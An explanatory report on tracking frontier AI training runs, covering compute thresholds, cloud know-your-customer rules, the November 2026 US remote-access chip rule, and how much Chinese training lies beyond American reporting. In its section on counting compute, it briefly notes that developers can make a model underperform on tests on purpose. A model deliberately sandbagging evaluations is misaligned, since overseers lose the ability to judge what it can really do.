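# Can China be included in a global system for tracking frontier AI training runs?

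## What does it mean to track a frontier training run?

A training run is the computation in which an AI model learns from data. The model starts as billions of numbers, called parameters, with more or less random values. Chips run text or images through the model, measure how far its output is from the right answer, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat this across trillions of words. Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, takes thousands of chips and weeks or months. Tracking a run means that some authority knows who is carrying it out, where, and with how much computing power ("compute"). Tracking does not itself restrict anyone, though many proposals attach restrictions to it.

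### Counting the operations

The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a run is its total number of FLOP. (Engineers give a chip's speed in FLOP per second, which is easy to mistake for the same thing. That is a rate, whereas the size of a run is the amount of work done by the end.)

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared FLOP with training cost and test scores, and preferred FLOP. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A developer can also estimate the total before the run begins, and an outsider can check it from hardware records without reading any code. Cost measures much the same thing, but nobody has settled which costs to include, such as salaries or failed experiments, and computing gets cheaper every year. Test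 scores are available only after training, and developers can make a model underperform on purpose.

The arithmetic is simple. In its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) multiplies four numbers: how many chips, for how many seconds, at what peak speed, and what share of that peak the chips actually reach. Take 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so suppose they reach 40% of their peak. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. Then:

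10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

A second method calculates the total from the model's size and the amount of training data. Training the most common type of language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens would also come out at 3.1 × 10^25 operations. Anyone checking a developer's report will want both figures. Erben and colleagues note that the two methods can differ by a factor of two without anybody cheating, but they would take a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that something is wrong.

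A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which somebody has to report a run. The example run exceeds the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but falls well short of 10^26, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force. To reach 10^26 in the same 90 days, the developer would need about 32,000 of these chips. With 10,000, the run would take more than nine months. The European Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, but an error of that size would not change whether the example exceeds either threshold.

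The example run is roughly the size of the one that produced OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and is no longer large. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates training compute when developers keep it private, puts GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 chips of an older type for 90 to 100 days. The biggest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, that of xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, some sixteen times as many as the example. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

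A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dated the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Experts also disagree about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which would prohibit training above a specific threshold. Those thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

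FLOP totals also leave things out. Every threshold regime that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews counts training compute, and none attaches a duty to inference, the computation a finished model performs when people use it. Yet a developer can get better answers from a smaller model by letting it compute for longer during use. A distilled model, which is trained on the outputs of a stronger one, can also be far more capable than its reported total suggests, because the European Commission's guidelines let its developer leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. And some developers now update their models continually, which makes it hard to say when one run stops and the next begins.

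### Why a large run is hard to hide

A frontier training run is harder to hide than most software development, which a few programmers can do anywhere on laptops. It requires many specialised chips, usually close together because they exchange data constantly, and enough electricity and cooling to keep them running. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site it tracks, Amazon and Anthropic's in New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Epoch's researchers find such sites through company announcements, building permits and satellite images, and when they don't know which chips are inside, they estimate the power from the visible cooling equipment. They can do this in China too. A November 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the computing capacity of Huawei's data center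 at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

However, Epoch AI warns that data centers under about 100 megawatts are harder to find. The 10,000 chips in the worked example have about a thirtieth of the computing capacity that Epoch AI gives for the record-holding site of June 2025. They could fit in a building that satellite analysts have overlooked, and their training run would still exceed the European threshold. Finding a data center also does not show that a training run is happening there, since one site can serve many customers and jobs at once.

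### Three places to collect the information

An authority that wants more than satellite pictures can ask the developer or the cloud company that rents out the chips, or it can take measurements at the data center.

Cloud companies already hold much of the information a tracking system would need. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on interviews with six of them. The table summarizes its findings.

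| Information | Does the cloud company have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, data traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How hard each chip is working | Some companies do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
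| The customer's code and training data | No | Does not arise |

A company can use the second row alone to calculate the maximum number of operations a customer could have performed. The example's 10,000 chips, running at full speed for 90 days, would perform 7.8 × 10^25 operations, so a customer who rented them for that long cannot have passed 10^26 at that company. The third and fourth rows help distinguish training from other work. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, steadily busy and with little traffic to the outside internet, look like a training run. Researchers have built software that sorts AI jobs by type with 95% accuracy on an academic data set. Heim and colleagues doubt that it would do as well in a commercial data center, and note that even a 5% error rate may be too high when each error could mean a false report to a regulator.

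The cloud company cannot see the rest of the customer's business, so a developer can split its work among several providers and none of them will observe a total above the threshold. Some developers have no outside provider. Google, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance run large data centers of their own, and a rule that treats them as cloud companies serving themselves relies on each of them to report on itself.

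The developer knows the purpose of the run, the design of the model, the data and the planned total compute. Erben and colleagues report that a developer can give a confident estimate of that total in the last days or weeks before a run begins, and that the run then typically lasts two to six months. An authority that hears from developers can therefore learn of a model before it exists, but it has to trust what they report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing threshold rules rest on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check for errors or omitted runs. When developers disclose nothing, outsiders have to estimate. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. For several of them, it could only infer the compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

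The third source of evidence is the chips and the buildings that house them. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) distinguishes accounting for every chip that could train a model from checking that the known chips are doing what their owner declared. Electricity records can help with the first task. For the second, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can usually reveal, within a day, a training run hidden among other declared work. Inspectors can also count the chips in person, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates as a strong but invasive method. Physical evidence depends less on anyone's honesty than the other two sources do. But a power meter cannot identify the customer or the model, so an authority would still need the other sources for that.

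### From banks to cloud companies

The proposal to make cloud companies the main source of information borrows from the know-your-customer (KYC) rules in banking. US law requires banks to verify who their customers are and who ultimately owns them, check risky customers more closely, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets international standards that its member governments write into their own laws.

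*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) works out in detail a kind of scheme that Microsoft and some researchers had already suggested for AI. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they can convert their invoices into FLOP, and under the scheme they would keep a running total for each customer. Before a customer crossed a threshold, initially set around the level of GPT-4, the company would have to identify the registered business behind the order, its directors, and anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it. The company would also ask in general terms what the compute was for, keep records, and report to the US government any customer who fitted an official "high-risk" profile. It could do all this without opening the customer's files.

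Egan and Heim describe a mixed record in banking. For more than a decade, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules and few banks followed them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 changed that. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 a day, customers broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could do the same by dividing a run among accounts or providers. To detect this, cloud companies would have to share information with each other, which US competition law may restrict.

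Egan and Heim's KYC proposal treated China as a source of risk from the beginning. US export controls kept the best chips from Chinese buyers but did not stop them from renting the same chips over a network, and KYC was meant partly to identify who was doing so. The proposal's warning signs include strong links to a "country of concern." Egan and Heim argued against a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers because a provider can switch off a rented chip at any moment, while an exported chip cannot be recalled, and because a ban would push China to focus on its own capability or find access elsewhere. Still, it would be odd to ask China to join a scheme that treats Chinese ownership as grounds for a report to the US government.

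A few months later, Heim and colleagues proposed a wider role for cloud companies, with four parts. As securers, they would protect models from theft. As record keepers, they would retain data on who used how much compute. As verifiers, they would check a customer's identity and compare its declared work with data from the machines. As enforcers, they could refuse or cut off a customer who broke the rules. The paper acknowledges that the companies are better equipped for some of these roles than others. They keep records and close accounts every day, but their defences would probably not stop hackers who work for a state, and they cannot yet confirm which data a customer trained on without looking at it.

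Heim and colleagues also distinguished keeping a record from sending it to an authority, an important distinction when more than one government is involved. A company could hold the information and release it only on a lawful demand. The researchers used the United States as their case study, but they thought the scheme would succeed only if many countries adopted it, because developers could otherwise move their work to the countries with the loosest rules.

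By then the US Commerce Department had proposed its own KYC rules for cloud companies with foreign customers. In April 2024, on the day public comment on those rules closed, Allison and Triolo (2024) published *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*. They considered how a possible agreement among governments, a global framework for tracking frontier training, could include China, the country most likely to be left out. They judged China to be the second-largest player in AI in companies, engineers and technology.

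## What do US cloud rules ask, and of whom?

US rules have taken two approaches to foreigners who rent computing power for AI. Between 2021 and 2024, the US government worked on a rule that would make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. An export control that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in any data center in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. Both approaches depend on identifying the customer, but a Chinese customer who is honest about its identity risks far more under the export control.

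### Reporting on foreign customers

The reporting approach began as a response to hacking rather than AI. In 2020, the SolarWinds breach revealed that hackers linked to Russia had entered the networks of the US government and its allies, in part by hijacking cloud services that Microsoft managed. In January 2021, in his last days in office, President Trump directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign account holders, so that hackers would find it harder to rent American servers anonymously. The industry objected, and Allison and Triolo report that the work stalled early in the Biden administration.

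President Biden's October 30, 2023 executive order on AI revived the idea and extended it to training runs. Developers subject to US law would report their own runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government. Foreign developers might never deal with a US official, so the cloud companies that rented them machines would report on them.

The Commerce Department published its proposal for the cloud companies in January 2024. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024) presents an analysis of the proposal by Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Each US cloud company would set up a customer identification program and report on it to the department. The company would record each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, telephone number and internet addresses, and try to identify the "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control the account.

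Once the cloud company knew that a foreign customer's order could result in a large model useful for cyberattacks, it would have 15 days to file a report. The report would give the training run's expected compute use, its start and end dates, and the kind of model being trained. It would also say how the customer protected the model from theft and whether there had been any security breaches. Billing records would supply some of this, but for the rest, Allison and Triolo expected cloud companies to rely on what their customers told them.

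Many customers rent from resellers, which buy capacity from a large cloud company and sell it on. Under the proposal, American suppliers would have to make their foreign resellers run the same kind of identification program and report training runs on the same criteria.

The department could also order "special measures" against a foreign customer with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, or against a whole country where many people used or resold American cloud services for that purpose. The cloud company would then have to close accounts or refuse to open them. It would have 180 days to comply, and the restriction would lapse after 365 days unless the department extended it. The department promised to consider the cost to American companies before acting, especially before restricting a whole country.

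Fist's main technical objection was that the proposal had no compute threshold. It defined the models by what they might be able to do and by size, "at least tens of billions of parameters", so a cloud company would have to guess the abilities of a model that nobody had trained yet. He suggested using the compute thresholds in Biden's order. He also doubted that identity checks would stop a determined customer, since anyone who can pay for a frontier training run can also afford false papers and shell companies.

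The proposal covered every foreign customer, but only on American clouds. According to Allison and Triolo, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure in 2024. The department would therefore have learned about a lot of foreign training, but nothing about what a Chinese company trained on its own servers or Alibaba's.

The Commerce Department hoped to finish the rule by the end of 2024, but it had not done so when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the training-run reports. Trump's 2021 order could still support the identity checks, but those checks alone would not require cloud companies to report training runs.

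### From accounts to chips

Five days before the revocation, the outgoing administration had published an export control rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with easier terms for some countries than others, and a new control on the weights (the trained parameters) of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private.

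The law firm Hogan Lovells lists 18 favored countries and territories, including the United States, Japan and Germany. Recipients of certain chip shipments would have to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside that group. This requirement affected cloud services because renting out chips over a network counted as a transfer. For the largest shipments, equal to about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the Bureau would have to receive the certificate before the first export.

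Exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

This left Chinese companies free to rent the chips they could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to January 2009, when the Bureau advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network. The Bureau took the same position in 2014.

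Chinese companies could not avoid the controls by buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that the license requirement has applied to those subsidiaries, wherever they operate, since November 17, 2023. The Bureau confirmed this on May 31, 2026, because its retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had created some doubt. A supplier therefore needed a license to sell chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company. From Washington's point of view, the control on sales achieved little if Chinese companies could still rent the chips.

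### The rule in force since November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes most of that gap. It is an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect on publication although the public can still comment, in this case until January 19, 2027. According to the press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for all AI.)

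The license requirement applies to the chips, not to the rental contract. Anyone who exports advanced chips, moves them between foreign countries, or transfers them within a country needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that gives "significant" computing power to certain companies. US export law defines "knowledge" broadly. It includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a seller has deliberately avoided finding out.

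The companies in question are those with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes mainland China and Hong Kong. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nscale, a British cloud company, had an agreement with Spring, a Singapore company that provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025 and used chips at a data center in Norway. Spring belongs to ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, so the ultimate-parent test treats it as Chinese despite its Singapore address.

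"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of a chip's power in US export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the fullest account of how to apply the threshold. The total can come from one data center or from several "linked" ones, meaning sites on a common network that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator's three modest data centers may therefore count as one large one. The law firm suggests that such operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and it expects companies to comment on how the total should be calculated.

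The license requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and later gives Chinese companies access above the threshold, whoever makes the change needs a license, even if they had no part in the original sale. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement if anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use, although US export law often disregards a small share of American content in foreign products.

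Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Under the rule, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The Bureau will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban, but operators have no assurance of getting a license. According to Morrison Foerster, the Bureau also made contestable assertions about the legality of earlier deployments, which gives operators another reason to worry about customers they took on in good faith.

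A separate part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will be diverted. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Chips for companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Bureau also threatens import restrictions and a worse status under US export controls for governments that tolerate evasion.

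The rule's know-your-customer duty requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This resembles the search for beneficial owners in the 2024 proposal, but the purpose is now to determine whether a transaction needs a license. The table compares the two.

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
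|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | US cloud companies and, through them, foreign resellers | Suppliers of advanced chips and data centers anywhere |
| Whose use matters | Any foreign customer's | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country |
| What triggers the duty | Training a large model that could help in cyberattacks | Access to more than 12,000,000 TPP |
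| What Washington receives | A report on the training run | A license application |
| What can happen to the customer | Loss of access if it, or its country, has a record of malicious cyber activity | Loss of access if the Bureau refuses a license |

### How small is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia lists the H100's speed as about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 TPP. This is consistent with a January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) that put the H200, a chip with the same computing speed and more memory, below 21,000 TPP. A total of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore equal to about 760 H100s.

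If a customer trains on 760 of these chips for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, rounding the peak to 10^15 operations a second as before, the result is:

760 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a fortieth of 10^26, the reporting threshold in Biden's order. The customer would have to run the same chips for more than ten years to reach 10^26, and for more than a year to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example, by contrast, come to about 158 million TPP, about thirteen times the licensing threshold. ByteDance's chips in Norway would exceed that threshold too. Even if each B200 counted only as much as the older, slower H100, 2,000 of them would come to 31.6 million TPP.

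A FLOP threshold measures computation performed, while a TPP threshold measures the capacity available. A Chinese company therefore exceeds the licensing threshold as soon as it has access to 2,000 H100s, whether it trains a model on them, lets customers use a finished one, or leaves them idle. The rule is simple to apply because an operator only has to count chips. But a complete list of license applications would not be a list of frontier training runs, since most entries could be for other uses.

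The rule applies regardless of use, with one exception. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because the Bureau does not see the same threat in them. But the chips that train a recommender can also train a language model, and ByteDance has obvious reasons to train both. An operator that relies on the exemption has to know which one its customer is training, without seeing the customer's code.

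### Cybersecurity, export control and safety

Allison and Triolo found three aims in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal: to make it harder for hackers to use American servers, to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls, and to learn about AI systems that might be dangerous in anyone's hands. The special measures came from the first aim, since they depended on malicious cyber activity. The requirement to report details of training runs owed more to the safety debate of 2023, when governments including China's met at Bletchley Park in Britain to discuss the risks of frontier AI.

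One report could serve all three aims, which must have appealed to the officials drafting the rule. The company being reported on had reason to object to this overlap. A Chinese developer might accept that an authority concerned with safety should know the size of its next model, but that authority could also use the report to decide which chips to deny the developer.

The main aim of the November rule is clearly export control, though the Bureau also mentions dangers that worry safety researchers, such as weapons of mass destruction and AI-assisted cyberattacks. But a safety regulator would want to know about any sufficiently large training run, whoever owns the developer. This rule singles out companies by nationality at a level far below the frontier, and it leaves a much larger run by a British or Japanese developer alone unless another part of the export controls applies.

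Safety reporting has meanwhile moved to the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its definition makes no exception for foreign companies. These developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

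A Chinese company that trained a large enough model and offered it to Americans could therefore come under both laws. Alibaba and ByteDance are well above the revenue threshold. But a state would struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no American offices or assets, and it has no power over a lab that trains in China for Chinese users. More importantly for tracking, neither law requires developers to give notice before a training run, so California may learn of an accident involving a model it never knew was being trained.

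### What a Chinese customer risks

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to rent 2,000 H100s abroad. Under the 2024 proposal, an American cloud company would have asked who owned the developer and reported any large training run to the US government. The developer would have lost some secrecy and might have feared special measures later, but it would have kept access to the chips as long as neither it nor its country was under such measures. Under the November rule, a truthful answer about ownership makes a license necessary. Good behavior would not remove that requirement, though it might help persuade the Bureau to approve the application.

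That gives it a reason to rent through a company whose Chinese ownership is hard to see, or to stay under 12,000,000 TPP at each of several unconnected data centers. The data center's operator has a reason not to look closely at a customer who pays on time. The investigation duty and the broad meaning of "knowledge" are meant to counter this, and they may well succeed for a public company with auditors and American investors. For example, Nscale's filings for a US share listing did not directly mention ByteDance, but a supporting document named Spring as a significant customer, and reporters connected Spring to ByteDance. A small data center with a single owner and no plans to sell shares would leave fewer documents to compare.

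Licensing could also produce information that the 2024 proposal would not have. Operators would have to explain whom they serve when they apply, and with a threshold of 760 chips, the Bureau would learn about Chinese customers much too small to appear in any register of frontier training. If it approved most applications from companies with ordinary commercial purposes, Chinese customers might come to see identification as a condition of access. The January 2026 rule is a partial precedent. It moved sales of chips like the H200 to buyers in China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, provided that the exporter met certain requirements.

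Some operators seem to be looking for other customers. Six days after the rule took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* that rents for Nvidia's B300 chips were falling. The chief executive of Liquid Compute told Bloomberg that Asian data centers were trying to "broker" their capacity into the United States. It is too early to tell how many operators will apply for licenses before the February deadline. A data center that replaces its Chinese customers with American ones does not need to apply. If those Chinese customers move their training to servers in China, neither license applications nor American cloud companies' records will show where it went.

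## How much frontier training would a scheme without China miss?

Without China, a tracking scheme would miss nearly all the frontier training done outside American companies. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* (Poleg) adds up the estimated training compute of notable models by country and finds that the United States and China together account for almost the whole total. China's share of the number of models is fairly small. Of the 33 models Epoch AI had identified above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, four were Chinese, two were French, one was Saudi, and the rest were trained by American companies.

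That count understates the loss, because Chinese developers get a lot of capability out of little compute. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models up to the end of 2025 trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skills in October 2026. Yet none of the Chinese training runs whose compute has been estimated so far appears to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a scheme with that threshold could receive no reports from China even if Beijing cooperated fully.

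### Companies and engineers

Allison and Triolo ranked China second based on its companies, software engineers and technology stacks, the layers from chips up to finished models. For *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) chose six leading developers: the startups DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai, and the much larger ByteDance and Alibaba. Tencent, Huawei and Meituan also train large models. A register that covered only AI labs would leave out Meituan, which is best known for food delivery.

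These companies earn and spend far less than their American rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the six leading Chinese firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together make from AI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Chinese developers have more influence than their revenue would suggest because most of them publish their models' weights for anyone to download. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, counts four Chinese models among the five best with open weights. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) found more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Developers in any country can train these models further, so a scheme without China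 would also miss the original training of some models developed elsewhere.

Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu run large clouds and compete with American providers, especially in poorer countries. ByteDance and Tencent also have big data centers. Chinese startups rent from Alibaba and ByteDance, and Wu and colleagues found that MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek were hiring people to build or run their own data centers. A Chinese know-your-customer rule would therefore require Alibaba and ByteDance to report on startups they compete with, and a separate rule would have to cover startups that own their machines.

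Engineers are harder to count, and papers are only a rough proxy, partly because many engineers at frontier companies publish little. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* summarizes Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026, in which China leads in AI publications, citations and patents, while the United States leads in notable models and private investment. In 2024, American researchers had 788 accepted papers on responsible AI, a field that includes bias and alignment, against 322 from China, but by 2025 China was ahead.

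Job advertisements give a better idea of where the engineers work. Of the postings that named a place, 93% named Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, and 63% named Beijing. So most of the people who know what the leading Chinese companies are training work in three cities under Chinese law, where a Chinese authority could question them far more easily than a foreign one could.

### Chips and chip software

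ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies own or can rent AI chips equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, based on each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. About 1.8 million of these H100-equivalents are inside China, or 9% of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates for the world. Epoch AI's customs data similarly show that since 2022, about 10% of AI compute has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72% in the United States.

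Chinese chips provide about 904,000 H100-equivalents of compute inside China, half of the country's total. Huawei's Ascend line supplies roughly 700,000 of that, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon supply most of the rest. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

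The other weakness of Chinese chips is software. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a mature set of tools that most AI code depends on. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese equivalents as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Many of these developers are preparing to use both Western and Chinese chips. ByteDance advertises for CUDA specialists and also gives priority to applicants who know the Chinese Ascend or Cambricon chips. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a way to keep chips computing while they exchange data. DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, but the code it published is the CUDA version.

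In June 2026, Wu and colleagues guessed that Chinese companies often used Chinese chips to run finished models but rarely for pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training. The example of training on Chinese chips that they found in Z.ai's postings was an image model with 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest model.

That same month, Meituan disclosed that it had trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked this against Meituan's other statements. Meituan had said its chips had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests the Ascend 910B or something similar. If such chips reached 30% of their peak speed, as Huawei has reported for one of its own large runs, 50,000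 of them would need about 33 days to train the model. Meituan has not published how long training took, but its account is plausible. LongCat-2.0 performs well below the leading models.

The evidence on DeepSeek is weaker. DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of the training of V4, released in April 2026, but neither company has said which stage. In a leaked conversation with investors, DeepSeek's founder reportedly mentioned about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of the later, lighter training, but this does not show that DeepSeek used them for pre-training. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

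Chinese companies can now carry out a training run of about 10^25 FLOP without American chips or cloud services. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips would take about 49 days to train a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, while 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory do it in five. But 49 days is practical for a company that can wait and pay for the electricity.

### Where Chinese companies train

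The table divides ChinaTalk's estimate by location. It also shows what the US government would learn under its abandoned 2024 reporting proposal and under its November 2026 licensing rule.

| Where the chips are | H100-equivalents | What Washington could learn |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned clouds | Part of about 1,026,000 | Customers and large training runs, had the 2024 proposal taken effect |
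| Other companies' data centers outside China | The rest of the 1,026,000 | License applications under the 2026 rule, and runs on resold American cloud capacity under the 2024 proposal |
| Nvidia and AMD chips inside China | About 912,000 | Nothing about their use |
| Chinese chips inside China | About 904,000 | Nothing |

About 64% of the compute available to Chinese companies is inside China, where no American cloud rule applies, according to ChinaTalk's figures. The amount these companies rent abroad is the least certain part of the estimate, ranging from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The share inside China would be three-quarters at the low end of that range and half at the high end.

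**American-owned clouds.** Some years ago, Osawa and Holmes's *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* reported that both companies were offering Chinese customers Nvidia servers outside China. Gardizy's *China's Nvidia Loophole* found that ByteDance had turned to chips in the United States. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Shenzhen University got access to A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud, which became known only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. A reporting rule would make the most difference for American-owned clouds, since the companies already hold the records.

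**Data centers in third countries.** According to Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("The risks for Chinese companies using Southeast Asian computing power are rising"), many Chinese AI companies had settled on a compromise the industry calls "train abroad, infer at home". They rented foreign data centers to train their models and ran the finished models in China. This was mostly legal before November 2026. Contracted data center capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) reports a New York Times finding that companies with some Chinese ownership or with Chinese customers built at least 29 of the region's 85 large data centers.

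The boundary between this group and the American clouds is not always clear. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute is a cluster in Johor that serves ByteDance and belongs to a project with Oracle, an American company. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia. A reporting duty on American clouds would not cover a Chinese customer of a Chinese cloud in Malaysia.

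**Nvidia and AMD chips inside China.** Chinese companies bought about half of these chips legally, before successive export controls stopped each type of sale, and smugglers brought in the rest. Some are of little use for frontier training. Nearly half of the legally bought compute is in Nvidia's H20, which runs finished models well but has only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. Nvidia does not service large clusters of smuggled chips, so their owners must fix breakdowns themselves. The Chinese government has also barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, as Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* notes.

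The US government has no legal means of learning what runs on Chinese chips inside China, and LongCat-2.0 shows that these chips can support a training run large enough to matter.

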